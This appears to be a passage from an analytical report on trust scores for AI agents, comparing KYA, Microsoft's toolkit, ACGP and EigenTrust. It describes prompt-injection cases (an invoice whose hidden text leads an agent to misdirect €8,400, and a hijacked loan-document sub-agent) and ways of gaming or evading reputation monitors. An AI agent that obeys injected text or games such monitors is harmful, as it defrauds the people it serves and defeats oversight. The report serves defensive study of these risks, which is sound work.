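Public incident records cannot show how often agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects publicly disclosed failures but warns that its numbers cannot show how common incidents are, because it has no count of the agents in use or of the runs that went well. *CORTEX* (2025), another scoring system, nevertheless bases its likelihood score on how often each type of incident appears in a public database. That score may partly measure which failures attract attention.

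No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an agent's trust score predicts its later misconduct. The closest evidence answers other questions:

- Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, applied two risk formulas to the same 13 agents. The rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas put only 46 percent of the agents in the same category. Neither formula faced a test against actual harm.
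- In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), language models used past interactions to identify the most reliable of four peers. The strongest models succeeded more than 85 percent of the time even on hard questions, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Past conduct can therefore be informative, but here it concerned correct answers to test questions.
- *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) compared a severity score with the recorded costs of 87 AI incidents and found a rank correlation of 0.58. This is the right kind of check, but the score rated threats and not agents.

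Quadri also reconstructed the Replit agent from public reports and gave it a score of 91. But this was a single case, and Quadri already knew how it had ended.

### One number or several

With a single trust score, a company can sort hundreds of agents and decide which to review first. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten component scores for this reason, but keeps the components available for diagnosis. High scores on most components can hide a serious weakness in another. If an agent scored 95 on nine components and 20 on security, an equally weighted average would be 87.5. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the total at 30 when security or either of two other key components scores 29.9 or less.

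The limit solves one problem but makes the total unstable near the threshold. If the same agent scored 30 on security, its average would be 88.5 and the limit would not apply. A difference of a tenth of a point in the security score could move the total by almost 60. Since Sediqin and colleagues found that results often vary between runs, an agent near the threshold could appear excellent in one run and dangerous in another.

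Rating an agent separately on each task avoids averaging unrelated abilities. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that philosophers and psychologists regard trust as specific to a situation or task. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) applies this idea to agents and proposes context-aware reputation profiles. Reader may be excellent at extracting amounts from invoices but poor at ignoring hidden instructions. A single score based mostly on thousands of correct amounts would hide the weakness that cost the employer €8,400.

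The consequences of a mistake also differ between tasks. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks by how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Drafting an e-mail is reversible, but a payment to a stranger may not be, so the same reliability could be good enough for drafting e-mails and too low for making payments.

The main drawback of separate ratings is that each is based on less evidence. At 40 invoices a week, Reader processes about 2,000 a year, but perhaps only ten contain a changed account number. Even if Reader handled all ten correctly, its true failure rate on such invoices could be as high as 26 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). The employer could combine the ratings to decide which agents to review first. But when an invoice contains a changed account number, the employer should phone the supplier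 whatever Reader's score is.

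## How trust scores rise and fall

An update rule sets how much a trust score changes after each action. If Reader extracts 100 account numbers correctly and gets the next one wrong, one rule might hardly change its score, while another might lock Reader out.

### Counting good and bad acts

One of the simplest rules only needs a count of a party's good and bad acts. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail set it out in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002):

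score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A new party scores 1/2, as if it had already done one good act and one bad act. The score estimates the probability that the party's next act will be good, assuming its behaviour stays the same.

After 100 good acts, Reader's score is 101/102, or 0.990. One bad act lowers it to 101/103, or 0.981, and Reader needs 101 further good acts to get back to 0.990. The rule reacts slowly because it gives an act from last year the same weight as one from this morning. If Reader failed every time after its first 100 good acts, its score would not drop below 0.5 until the 101st failure.

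A *forgetting factor* gives older acts less weight. Before recording each new act, the system multiplies its counts of good and bad acts by the factor, a number between 0 and 1. It then adds 1 to the count for that kind of act. With a factor of 0.9, the count of good acts in a long clean record approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the score settles at 11/12, or 0.917. A bad act then leaves counts of 9 good and 1 bad, and the score falls to 10/12, or 0.833.

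| Forgetting factor | Score with a clean record | After one bad act | Bad acts in a row before the score drops below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after 100 good acts | 0.990 | 0.981 | 101 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 69 |
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 0.833 | 7 |

A short memory makes a change show up sooner, but it also discards evidence. With a factor of 0.9, an agent that fails once in 100 acts and one that fails once in 1,000 both score near 0.917 most of the time. The effect of a bad act also fades quickly. After its mistake, Reader would need only one more week of 40 correct invoices for its score to climb back to 0.915, and a manager who checked scores once a week might never see the drop. A company can avoid this by discounting old acts on a calendar schedule, such as halving both counts every three months.

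The rule also depends on someone labelling each act as good or bad. Reader's false account number would have counted as a good act until the supplier complained. Once relabelled as bad, it would count the same as misreading an amount by one cent.

### KYA's runtime rules

KYA handles severity by giving each kind of misconduct its own debit. Every party starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Quadri's paper lists five debits, from 2 to 15 points, and the software's download page, Veldt Labs' *veldt-kya*, adds three more:

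| Signal | Debit | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-tenant attempt: reaching for the data of another organisation that shares the software | 15 | Quadri |
| Data leak | 10 | Quadri |
| Policy violation | 7 | Veldt Labs |
| Hallucination: a statement that the agent's sources do not support | 5 | Veldt Labs |
| Out-of-scope call: trying to use a tool that is not on the agent's list | 3 | Quadri |
| Refused tool call: the user lacks the role that the tool requires | 2 | Quadri |
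| Action blocked by a company rule | 2 | Quadri |
| Attack received, even if the agent resisted it | 1 | Veldt Labs |

The score places the party in one of four bands: trusted (75 and above), neutral (40 to 74), risky (15 to 39) or blocked (below 15).

Suppose an agent leaks some customer data. Its score drops from 50 to 40, the lowest value in the neutral band. An out-of-scope call takes it to 37, which is risky, and a cross-tenant attempt then lowers it to 22. A second leak brings it to 12, and KYA classes the agent as blocked. An agent that made only out-of-scope calls, which carry a smaller penalty, would become risky after the fourth and blocked after the twelfth.

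The size of the debits does not always match the reasons given for them. Quadri calls an out-of-scope call the "strongest single signal" because it suggests an intention to act beyond the agent's configured tools, yet its debit is less than a third of the debit for a leak. He also argues that hallucinations should weigh less than misconduct because detectors raise more false alarms about them, but the package debits more for a hallucination than for an out-of-scope call.

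None of the paper's five debits clearly fits what Reader did with Dana's invoice. Reader used only the tool it was supposed to and sent nothing outside the company. But KYA counts a successful prompt injection as a policy violation, so Reader would lose 7 points if a detector flagged the hidden text. Otherwise, its score would stay at 50 until someone investigated and entered the finding.

### Recovery and the empty band

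Quadri says the scores recover over time, but his paper does not give the speed of recovery or the value at which it stops. The stopping point matters because KYA's published rules do not reward good work. If recovery ends at the starting value of 50, no party can reach the trusted band at 75 unless an administrator puts it there. If recovery continues past 50, an agent can become trusted by staying idle.

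The paper and the package description do not specify which of these happens. A company that wants to use the trusted band should therefore first test the software by leaving a party without signals and checking where its score ends up.

Recovery through time solves a problem with the beta rule, which rewards only good acts. A blocked agent cannot perform good acts, so under that rule it could never return. But recovery through time also raises the score without any new evidence. If half the distance to 50 disappeared every 30 days, the agent blocked at 12 would have 31 points after one month and 40.5 after two, which is neutral again, whether or not anyone had fixed the cause of the leaks.

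### Variety and repetition

KYA also calculates a separate misbehaviour score, which it adds to the static risk score. This number rises with misconduct, so a high value is bad. It covers a limited period, 24 hours by default:

misbehaviour score = min(50, sum of w(s) × log2(1 + c(s)))

Here c(s) is the number of times signal s occurred during that period, and w(s) is that signal's weight. The logarithm keeps a single repeated fault from dominating the score. An agent stuck in a loop might make the same refused call 1,000 times, but together those calls count only about ten times as much as a single call.

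According to Quadri, the formula penalises variety more than repetition. In his example, an agent that makes one out-of-scope call and leaks personal data once looks more suspicious than an agent that makes ten out-of-scope calls. The arithmetic supports this only under a condition. One event contributes log2(2) = 1 times its weight, and ten events contribute log2(11) = 3.46 times. The agent with two kinds of misconduct therefore scores higher only if

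w(leak) > 2.46 × w(out-of-scope call)

If the two weights were equal, the varied agent would score 2 and the repetitive one 3.46, which is the opposite of what Quadri claims. Three repetitions would be enough to match one event of each kind.

The paper does not give the weights in this formula. Quadri's example works if the trust score's debits, the nearest published substitute, are used instead. The varied agent then scores 3 + 10 = 13, and the repetitive one scores 3 × 3.46 = 10.4. But one out-of-scope call and one refused tool call would score only 5, less than the 10.4 for ten out-of-scope calls. The paper has five signals, so there are 20 ways to choose one to repeat and another to combine with it. Variety scores higher in six of them, all of which add a leak or a cross-tenant attempt to a minor signal. With these weights, the formula penalises repetition less than a plain count would,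 but in most cases it still ranks ten repetitions above two different offences.

The short window can hide repeated leaks. An agent that leaks data once every 25 hours never has more than one leak counted in this score. The trust score would reveal the pattern if it recovered slowly enough after each leak.

### Rules in other systems

Other developers use quite different rules. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, described in the tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, scores an agent on five components: policy compliance and security (25 percent each), output quality (20 percent), and efficiency and cooperation with other agents (15 percent each). ACGP's *Trust System* is part of a proposed protocol for governing agents, and KavachOS is a commercial product.

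| System | Starting value | Gains | Losses | Effect of time | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYA | 50 out of 100 | None described | 1 to 15 per signal | Score recovers | Waiting |
| Microsoft | 500 out of 1,000 | A success moves two components a tenth of the way to their maximum | A failure moves one component a tenth of the way to zero. An example violation costs 50 points. | 2 points lost per idle hour | Good acts |
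| ACGP | 0.5 to 0.6 out of 1 | 0.02 per successful action, 0.01 per high-quality record of a run | 0.05 for a low-quality record, 0.08 for a human override, 0.10 for a blocked action, 0.15 for crossing a "tripwire" | None given for the score. A separate "trust debt" shrinks by 5 percent a day. | Good acts, or a manual reset after an investigation |
| KavachOS | 50 out of 100 | 1 per 100 allowed calls, up to 25 | 5 per denied call, 10 per attempt to gain extra privileges | Bonus after 7 and 30 days | More allowed calls, up to the limit |

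Microsoft's component scores work much like the beta rule with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Each new value is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If every component starts at 0.5, which would produce the default trust score of 500, a successful task adds 22.5 points and a failed one removes 10. Microsoft says the asymmetry is intentional, because an agent can fail a task while following every rule.

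The scoring is lenient. Each successful task raises the compliance component, and failures never lower it. An agent that failed nine tasks out of ten but broke no rules would average about 545 points, more than it started with. Even if an agent's security component fell to zero, full marks on the other four would leave it with 750 points, enough for Microsoft's "trusted" tier, which begins at 700. The toolkit has a separate monitor that quarantines an agent after ten denied attempts to use a capability, but by default it releases the agent after 15 minutes.

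An idle agent regains points in KYA, on the assumption that old misconduct matters less over time, but loses points in Microsoft's toolkit, on the assumption that old evidence of good conduct also matters less. Both ideas are reasonable, but at Microsoft's rate of 2 points an hour, Ledger, which pays invoices once a week, could lose 336 points between runs. That would take a new agent from 500 to 164, in the lowest tier, even if it made no mistakes. The beta rule with forgetting by the calendar shrinks the counts of both good and bad evidence, so high and low scores drift towards 0.5.

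Published rules can also contain plain errors. Under KavachOS's formula, an agent older than 30 days qualifies for both age bonuses, worth 10 and 5 points. But the worked example, for a 40-day-old agent with 200 allowed calls, adds only the 10 points and gives a score of 62 instead of the 67 that the formula produces.

### Why a loss usually outweighs a gain

Most designers take away more points for a bad act than they give for a good one. The ratio between them determines how much misconduct a party can get away with. If a good act adds G points and a bad act removes L, the score tends to fall only when the share of bad acts exceeds

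G / (G + L)

In ACGP, a successful action adds 0.02 to an agent's score and a blocked one removes 0.10, so the score rises overall if fewer than one in six actions are blocked. Twenty successful actions raise a new agent's score from 0.5 to 0.9, where ACGP's "excellent" level starts, and Ledger could complete that many with half a week's invoices.

A company that wanted the score to fall whenever more than one payment in 1,000 went wrong would need a loss 999 times as large as the gain. If each good payment added 0.02, a single error would lower the score by almost 20 on a scale that ends at 1. Adding and subtracting fixed amounts therefore works poorly for rare, serious failures, and it makes more sense to count them separately than to let successes cancel them.

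A bad act also carries more information than a good one. Suppose that reliable agents misdirect one payment in 1,000 and unreliable agents misdirect one in 50. A reliable agent is only about 1.02 times as likely as an unreliable one to make a payment correctly, but an unreliable agent is 20 times as likely to misdirect one. It therefore takes about 156 correct payments to offset one misdirected payment, even without counting the loss from the mistake.

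Large losses are a problem when detectors make mistakes. At the false-alarm rate that Nian and colleagues measured for Aegis, a company rule would wrongly block one of Ledger's payments about every two weeks, and KYA would deduct 2 points each time. Without recovery, Ledger would fall from 50 into the risky band in about three months despite doing nothing wrong. This alone makes some recovery necessary, along with a way to cancel mistaken debits.

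### After a new model or prompt

If the supplier replaces Ledger's model or rewrites its instructions, keeping the old score gives the new version credit or blame it did not earn. Resetting the score discards evidence that may still be relevant, since the tools and much of the software are the same.

A full reset also creates a loophole. According to Veldt Labs, even a one-line edit to an agent's prompt changes its KYA fingerprint. If every new fingerprint brought a new score, the team behind a blocked agent could clear the agent's record by changing one sentence. KYA avoids this, since Quadri describes an alert and a review by the operator when the fingerprint changes, but no change to the trust score.

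A company could instead discount the old evidence. With the beta rule, it would multiply the counts of good and bad acts by a number that reflects how well the old record predicts what the new version will do. If that number is 0.1, an agent with 100 good acts drops from 0.990 to 0.917, and an agent with 20 good and 80 bad acts rises from 0.206 to 0.25. Both scores move towards 0.5, and new evidence will change them faster than before.

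Raising the bad score at all may be too generous when the same team wrote both versions. A more cautious policy lets a change lower a good score but keeps a bad score unchanged until the new version passes a test. The employer could test the new version of Reader on stored invoices, including the one that misled the old version and others with different hidden instructions. ACGP allows an administrator to reset a score after an investigation, but its example sets the new score to 0.7, which would give an agent returning from an incident a better score than a newcomer.

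KYA's fingerprint does not detect when a provider updates a model without changing its name. Microsoft's toolkit instead compares the mix of actions an agent has taken recently with the mix in its history, and raises an alert when the difference exceeds a threshold. This would catch an agent that used to read files and suddenly starts calling outside services, but not a version of Reader that had become easier to mislead, because Reader opens the same invoices with the same tool whether or not it obeys the text inside them.

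### Known weaknesses of reputation systems

Online marketplaces struggled with dishonest ratings long before AI agents existed, and three of the problems apply here directly.

A party with a bad score can return under a new name. In KYA, a blocked agent with 12 points would have 50 after registering again. An attacker can also create many identities at once, which is known as a *Sybil attack*. Inside one company, an administrator can refuse the second registration, but there may be nobody who can do this between organisations.

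The usual response is to make newcomers start with low scores or earn trust slowly, which also burdens honest newcomers. KTP, an independent protocol proposal, caps scores at 40 for agents from new lineages and at 70 for agents from slightly older ones. An established agent can vouch for a newcomer and lend it part of its own trust. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), an individual's IETF draft and not an adopted standard, starts from a few well-known identities with a fixed score of 1.0. Trust flows outward from them through records of dealings that both sides have confirmed, so a thousand fake accounts that deal only with one another have no path to a trusted source.

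Another reply is to tie each agent to its owner, so that a new agent inherits the owner's history. MolTrust's vendor paper *Know Your Agent (KYA)*, which is unrelated to Quadri's software, calls for signed credentials that link an agent to its principal and to liability. Tying agents to owners conflicts with anonymity. In the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe, an agent's credential would not reveal that its owner had also run an agent the service had already banned.

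A dishonest party can build a good record with small transactions and then cheat on a large one. Suppose an agent makes 40 correct payments of €100 and then sends €8,400 to an accomplice. Under the beta rule, its score is still 41/43, or 0.953. If the system instead counts each €100 as one act, the score falls to 41/126, or 0.325.

Weighting by value improves the record, but only after the money has gone. Limiting what a party can do in a single step, whatever its score, protects better. KTP instead gives more credit for conduct in difficult conditions, so 10,000 transactions during crises count for more than 100,000 in calm periods. The same idea would help with Reader, even though Reader had no dishonest plan. Correctly handling a few invoices that contained hidden instructions would have been better evidence than handling another thousand ordinary ones.

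Parties can collude by praising one another or joining forces against a rival. Xiong and colleagues found reviewers who appeared to be coordinating. Operators usually respond by accepting ratings only from parties that can prove they dealt with the agent, limiting how much any one group can contribute, and looking for clusters of accounts that mostly rate each other. Real customers can form such clusters too, so the last method produces some false accusations.

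KYA is less vulnerable to false praise because its signals come from the company's own software. An outsider may still be able to lower a score, because Veldt Labs deducts a point when an agent receives an attack, even if the agent resists it. An agent that started at 50 and refused eleven malicious e-mails would fall into the risky band if it had no time to recover. Agents that read outside mail would also score worse than agents that do not, however well they defended themselves. Attacks received are better treated as a measure of exposure and kept out of the trust score.

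### How people's supervision changes

People adjust how much they rely on agents without calculating anything. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined this in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by comparing users according to how many sessions they had completed. Claude Code normally asks for permission before certain actions, but users can let it approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt it while it works.

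Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By around 750 sessions, the share rose to more than 40 percent. Interruptions also increased, from about 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users.

The two trends seem to contradict each other if approval and interruption both measure trust. Anthropic interprets them as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the comparison is observational. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the product, which would leave more trusting users in the experienced group. Experienced users may also give the agent different tasks.

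The finding is a problem for scores that treat human intervention as a sign of failure. ACGP deducts 0.08 for each human override. If every interruption counted as an override, the same agent would lose 0.40 points over 100 turns with a new user and 0.72 with an experienced one, although the experienced user relies on it more. An interruption may show that the agent made a mistake, that the user changed their mind, or that the user was paying attention. The system would have to record the reason for an interruption before using it as evidence about the agent.

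## Whose score changes after a harmful action

The fraudster who planted the hidden text has no trust score in the employer's system, so the €8,400 loss can lower only Dana's, Ledger's or Reader's score. Each of them did something that let the payment through.

Whose score should fall depends on the purpose of the score. A score that predicts conduct should fall for the party whose future conduct now looks worse, while one meant as an incentive should fall for a party that can prevent a repeat. A lower score will not make Ledger more careful, but it might lead the team that runs Ledger to add a check.

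### Five ways to assign a debit

The simplest rule lowers the score of the party that executed the harmful action. It is easy to automate, because the software that handles a tool call can usually identify which agent made it. It also counts a fault against the party that has it, provided the auditor picks the right action. In Dana's case, Reader extracted the account number, Ledger submitted the batch and Dana released it, so each executed an action that the auditor could pick.

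A second rule lowers the score of the orchestrator, which chose the sub-agent, had access to the whole task and could have checked the result. The executor rule achieves nothing when the sub-agent exists for only one task and will never run again. It also lets a team protect its orchestrator's score by giving every risky step to a disposable sub-agent. But the second rule can penalize an orchestrator that had no way to detect the fault.

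The employer could instead lower the score of Dana, who gave the instruction. She has a lasting identity and can revoke Ledger's access. Lowering her score makes sense if her instruction was reckless or she ignored a warning. Otherwise her score would measure the quality of software that someone else may have chosen for her.

Several parties can also share a debit, but the auditor then needs a basis for dividing it. Halpern's degrees of responsibility do not provide one, because Dana and the fraudster had the same degree. Microsoft's *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* names four ways to split a reward among agents that worked together: equally, by trust, by hierarchy or by contribution. Some of these work badly for debits. For example, if Ledger had 60 points and Reader 40, splitting a 10-point debit by trust would take 6 from Ledger and 4 from Reader, so Ledger would lose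 more because of its better record. Splitting by contribution is fairer, but the auditor must first know what each party contributed.

The last option is to lower a score kept for the pair. Reader has no record of earlier payments, and Ledger has one but relies on Reader's output. Either might work well with a different partner, so the fault may lie in the combination. The drawback is that most pairs would have little evidence behind their scores. Ten orchestrators and ten sub-agents form 100 possible pairs, most of which will rarely work together.

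### A shared fault under each rule

Suppose every party starts at 50, each failure deducts 10 points, and no score recovers. A faulty sub-agent, Reader, serves three orchestrators and fails once for each. If the system debits the orchestrators, all three drop to 40 while Reader stays at 50, and nothing in the scores points to Reader. If the system debits the executor, Reader drops to 20 and the common cause is obvious.

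Now suppose one careless orchestrator gives three different sub-agents a task each, without the information needed to do it safely, and each sub-agent fails once. The executor rule puts the three sub-agents at 40 and leaves the orchestrator at 50, so this time the scores under the executor rule don't show that the orchestrator was the cause.

| Rule | One faulty Reader, three orchestrators | One careless orchestrator, three sub-agents |
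|---|---|---|
| Debit the executor | Reader 20, orchestrators 50 each | Orchestrator 50, sub-agents 40 each |
| Debit the orchestrator | Reader 50, orchestrators 40 each | Orchestrator 20, sub-agents 50 each |
| Split equally | Reader 35, orchestrators 45 each | Orchestrator 35, sub-agents 45 each |
| Debit both in full | Reader 20, orchestrators 40 each | Orchestrator 20, sub-agents 40 each |
| Debit the pair | Three pairs at 40 | Three pairs at 40 |

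In KYA's bands, a score of 40 is still neutral and a score from 15 to 39 is risky. The wrong rule leaves every party neutral, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Splitting the debit equally puts the common cause in the risky band in both cases and keeps the other parties out of that band.

If Ledger always works with Reader, no way of splitting the debit will show which of them is at fault, because they lose the same number of points every time. The employer would have to pair Reader with another orchestrator for a while, or test it separately on stored invoices. A busy orchestrator also collects more debits than a less busy one with the same failure rate. Under the orchestrator rule, three failures lower the score by 30 points whether they occur in 3,000 tasks or in six, so the employer should look at the number of tasks as well as the score.

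A common cause can also be missed when copies of the same agent have different names. If each of the three orchestrators ran its own copy of Reader under a separate name, the executor rule would put the three copies at 40, and the scores would again not show the shared fault. KYA records which agents were copied from which. According to Quadri, when an original's risk score rises, KYA adds 8 points to the risk of its direct copies, 4 to copies of those copies and 2 to the next generation. The adjustment passes from the original to its copies, so it would not help when the copies fail first.

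The opposite error is to record one agent under two names, for example when a company registers it under one name and the company's monitoring software reports it under another. Two 10-point debits, one under each name, would then leave two scores of 40 instead of one of 30. KYA standardises agents' names to prevent this.

A company can avoid committing to one rule by storing every party's name with each failure. It can then count failures by executor, by orchestrator and by pair, and look for a name that recurs. It can't do this if it stores only the resulting scores.

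### KYA's orchestrator debit

KYA's stated rule is to debit the orchestrator. If orchestrator A calls sub-agents B, C and D, and one of them triggers a signal, the software labels the signal with A's name and lowers only A's trust score. Quadri wants to stop a responsible orchestrator from hiding behind a "puppet", his word for a sub-agent that takes the blame.

The label is stored in a field called `actor_agent_key`. By default, KYA fills this field with the agent's own key, the name under which the agent runs. KYA's connections to three popular agent toolkits (Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK) include this default. Quadri says this default is why the orchestrator debit works without extra configuration.

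Whether it does so depends on which agent reports the event. In the invoice example there are three possibilities:

- Reader runs inside Ledger's session, and KYA records Reader's events under Ledger's key. The default fills the actor field with `ledger`, and Ledger loses points.
- Reader has its own connection to KYA and reports its own events. The default fills the field with `reader`, and Reader loses points.
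- Reader reports its own events, but a developer has set the actor field to `ledger`. Ledger loses points.

Read literally, the default therefore produces the executor rule whenever a sub-agent reports for itself. Quadri's examples do not resolve the matter. In one, the calls to three sub-agents explicitly carry the orchestrator's key, which matches the third possibility. In another, a sub-agent tries to use a forbidden tool and KYA debits both the sub-agent and the orchestrator, although the stated rule would not debit the sub-agent. The package's own example leaves the choice to the developer. Veldt Labs shows several automated judges assessing an agent's input and output to decide whether something went wrong, after which the code lowers the score of whichever party the developer has named.

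Quadri reports that the orchestrator's score moved correctly in all the cases he constructed, and that the sub-agents' scores fell again when he switched the default off. The mechanism therefore works in at least one arrangement. A company can test its own arrangement by having Reader request a forbidden but harmless tool and checking whose score falls.

Quadri also simulated an attack on a bank's loan agents. The orchestrator, Loan Triage, sends uploaded documents to a sub-agent called Document Verification. An attacker takes over the sub-agent and uses it to send the orchestrator misleading material. Quadri cites success rates of 40 to 78 percent for this kind of attack on undefended systems. The orchestrator breaks no rule itself, so without KYA's debit its trust score would not change. With the debit, when each malicious call leaks data, the score falls into the risky band at the second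 call and the blocked band at the fourth.

The debits reach the orchestrator as intended, but here the orchestrator, Loan Triage, is being misled. If KYA debits it alone, the bank will block Loan Triage, while Document Verification keeps its 50 points and can continue serving other orchestrators. The same problem arose with the shared Reader, though the cause there was a fault rather than an attacker. KYA's stated rule suits a careless or scheming orchestrator better than the attack Quadri uses to demonstrate it. Debiting both agents, as in his other example, would have exposed the compromised one.

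### The premium for risky sub-agents

KYA separately raises an orchestrator's static risk score by up to 25 points for delegating to risky agents, whether or not those agents have done anything wrong while working for it. In Quadri's example, Loan Triage scores 61, including 8 points for delegating to a high-risk agent that reviews loan applications. Without those points, it would score 53, assuming no multiplier applied, and fall from the high category to medium.

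The premium applies only once KYA has enough observations, so an orchestrator is not penalized merely because a sub-agent is new. In a control run with clean new sub-agents, there were no false alarms. But this condition also means that an orchestrator that keeps replacing its sub-agents may never incur the premium.

The debit could also undermine the premium. If the premium depends on a sub-agent's own record of misconduct, as the need for observations suggests, then recording every failure against the orchestrator keeps the sub-agent's record clean. Ledger would lose trust each time Reader failed, but another team considering Reader would see neither a low trust score nor a reason for a premium.

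Quadri argues that neither mechanism is enough by itself to attribute the simulated attack. His figures support this for the premium but not for the debit. With the premium alone, the orchestrator's trust score never changes, however often the sub-agent misbehaves. With the debit alone, at 3 points per out-of-scope call, the orchestrator becomes risky at the fourth call, and adding the premium doesn't change that. The premium does change the risk score, which may help a company spot a dangerous arrangement before anything happens.

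### Trust caps, neighbours and recommendations

Microsoft's toolkit passes trust in the other direction, from parent to child. Before May 2026, an agent created by another agent started with the default 500 points out of 1,000 and could earn points up to the maximum. Microsoft's *ADR 0016* (2026), a design decision record, points out that a parent with 300 points could therefore create a child that became more trusted than itself and so gain, through that child, powers it did not have. Microsoft decided that the parent's trust would set a ceiling for the child's.

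If Ledger has 300 points and Reader would otherwise have 700, the cap makes Reader count as 300 when it works for Ledger. If Ledger has 800 and Reader 300, the cap changes nothing. The cap prevents an agent from gaining authority by delegating, much like the rule that a sub-agent's permissions cannot exceed its parent's, but it does not assign responsibility. It does not lower Ledger's score when Reader makes a mistake, so a careless orchestrator with 800 points keeps them all until some other rule deducts points.

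When teams share a sub-agent, the cap should apply to each job separately. Otherwise an orchestrator with 100 points could lower Reader's score to 100 for every other team by giving it a task.

When an agent loses points, the toolkit can also deduct points from its neighbours, meaning the agents it has dealt with. In Microsoft's example, agent A loses 50 points for a policy violation and its neighbour B loses 7.5. With the same amounts each time, after three failures by the faulty Reader, Reader would lose 150 points and each of the three orchestrators would lose 22.5. This makes the common cause clear and still gives the orchestrators a mild warning. But each orchestrator loses points for all three failures, including the two it had no part in, because the deductions are based on past contact rather than involvement in the event.

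Another Microsoft control compares an agent's actions with a plan the agent declared in advance. A company can let an unplanned action go ahead but have the control lower the agent's trust score and send an alert (Microsoft, 2026). Lowering the score requires little investigation, because a mismatch with the plan is easy to establish. The control would probably have missed the fraud, since Ledger planned to pay 40 invoices and paid 40. It could also penalize the wrong agent. Sub-agents inherit a narrowed version of the orchestrator's plan, so if the orchestrator leaves out a necessary step, the sub-agent that takes that step loses points.

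EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, derives trust from recommendations. Each party i counts its satisfactory dealings with party j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, treating a negative result as zero. It then divides the result by its total for all parties to get c(i, j), the share of its trust that it gives to j. The overall trust in j is

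t(j) = c(1, j) × t(1) + c(2, j) × t(2) + …

so a recommendation counts for more when it comes from a trusted party. The system repeats the calculation until the values settle. It also reserves some trust for a few parties chosen in advance, which makes it harder for a group of newcomers to raise one another's scores.

If Ledger has a balance of 30 good dealings with Reader and 10 with another sub-agent, it gives Reader 0.75 of its trust. One misdirected payment changes 30 to 29 and the share to 0.744, so the loss of €8,400 would have little effect under EigenTrust. The change would also apply to Reader, the party rated, while Ledger's own trust depends on what others report about Ledger. EigenTrust also penalizes newcomers, because an agent with no history receives the same share of zero as an agent with a bad one. Quadri says that the observation requirement in KYA's premium avoids this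 penalty.

### Malicious orders and injected instructions

A sound agent can lose its reputation by carrying out a malicious order. Suppose a dishonest colleague of Dana's tells Ledger to send customer records to a private address. Ledger has permission to read the records and send e-mail, so it obeys. The executor rule lowers Ledger's score for a data leak and leaves the colleague at 50, just as it spares the careless orchestrator. The colleague can then do the same with two more agents, leaving all three agents at 40 and the colleague still at 50.

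Ledger may still deserve part of the debit. Tomašev and colleagues use *zone of indifference*, a term from research on human organisations, to mean the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that in current AI systems this range includes almost everything that does not trigger a safety filter. A subtly wrong instruction can then pass down a long delegation chain with nobody questioning it. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or to refer to a person.

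By this standard, whether it is fair to lower an agent's score depends on what the agent could have noticed. Ledger had earlier payments to compare with the new account number, so it had a reason to stop and ask. Reader had no earlier payments to compare, although it should have treated text inside an invoice as data instead of an instruction. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent may be less likely to challenge a request because its training favours agreeing with users and following instructions. The agent's score can reasonably reflect that tendency, but its developers are responsible for correcting it.

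The scoring must also give justified refusals their own label, one that doesn't lower the agent's score. If Ledger stops a payment because the account number has changed, and a developer's code logs this as a failed task, Microsoft's toolkit will lower Ledger's score for output quality. An agent that pays without asking would then keep a better score than one that asks.

The converse problem is lowering a person's score because of an instruction that someone else injected. KYA keeps people in the same table as agents, and the session in Dana's case ran under her name. If hidden text made Ledger request a tool reserved for administrators, KYA would refuse the request because Dana lacks the administrator's role. A system that attributed this refusal to the user would lower Dana's score for a request she never made.

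The largest debit in KYA, 15 points, raises the same difficulty. It applies when an agent tries to reach another organisation's data, which Quadri says typically results from prompt injection or a compromised upstream caller. The agent has therefore often been deceived. A large debit may still be a sensible warning that the agent is easy to deceive, but it's poor evidence of bad intent, and worse evidence about the person whose session the agent was using.

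For the €8,400, the evidence supports lowering the scores of Reader, which obeyed the hidden text, and Ledger, which submitted a new account number without comparing it with earlier ones. It supports little or no reduction in Dana's score, because the approval screen did not show account numbers. The screen has no trust score to lower. The employer should redesign it, and lowering Dana's score for the screen's faults would only make that need harder to see.

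### How often automated attribution is right

Some trust score deductions need no investigation. When Ledger requests a forbidden tool, the software that refuses the request can identify the agent that made it. But when a payment is misdirected, every call leading to it was permitted, so someone has to work out which agent went wrong. Developers have tried to automate this by giving a language model the transcript of the failed run.

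The best-known test is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers asked language models to identify both. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

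AgenTracer, also from 2025, tries to improve on this by training a model for the job, using labelled examples made by replaying failed runs with corrected steps and by inserting faults into successful ones. It reports that this relatively small model outperformed much larger commercial ones on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent. However, the diagnostic methods in Nian and colleagues' 2026 watermarking experiments were still right only about half the time at best.

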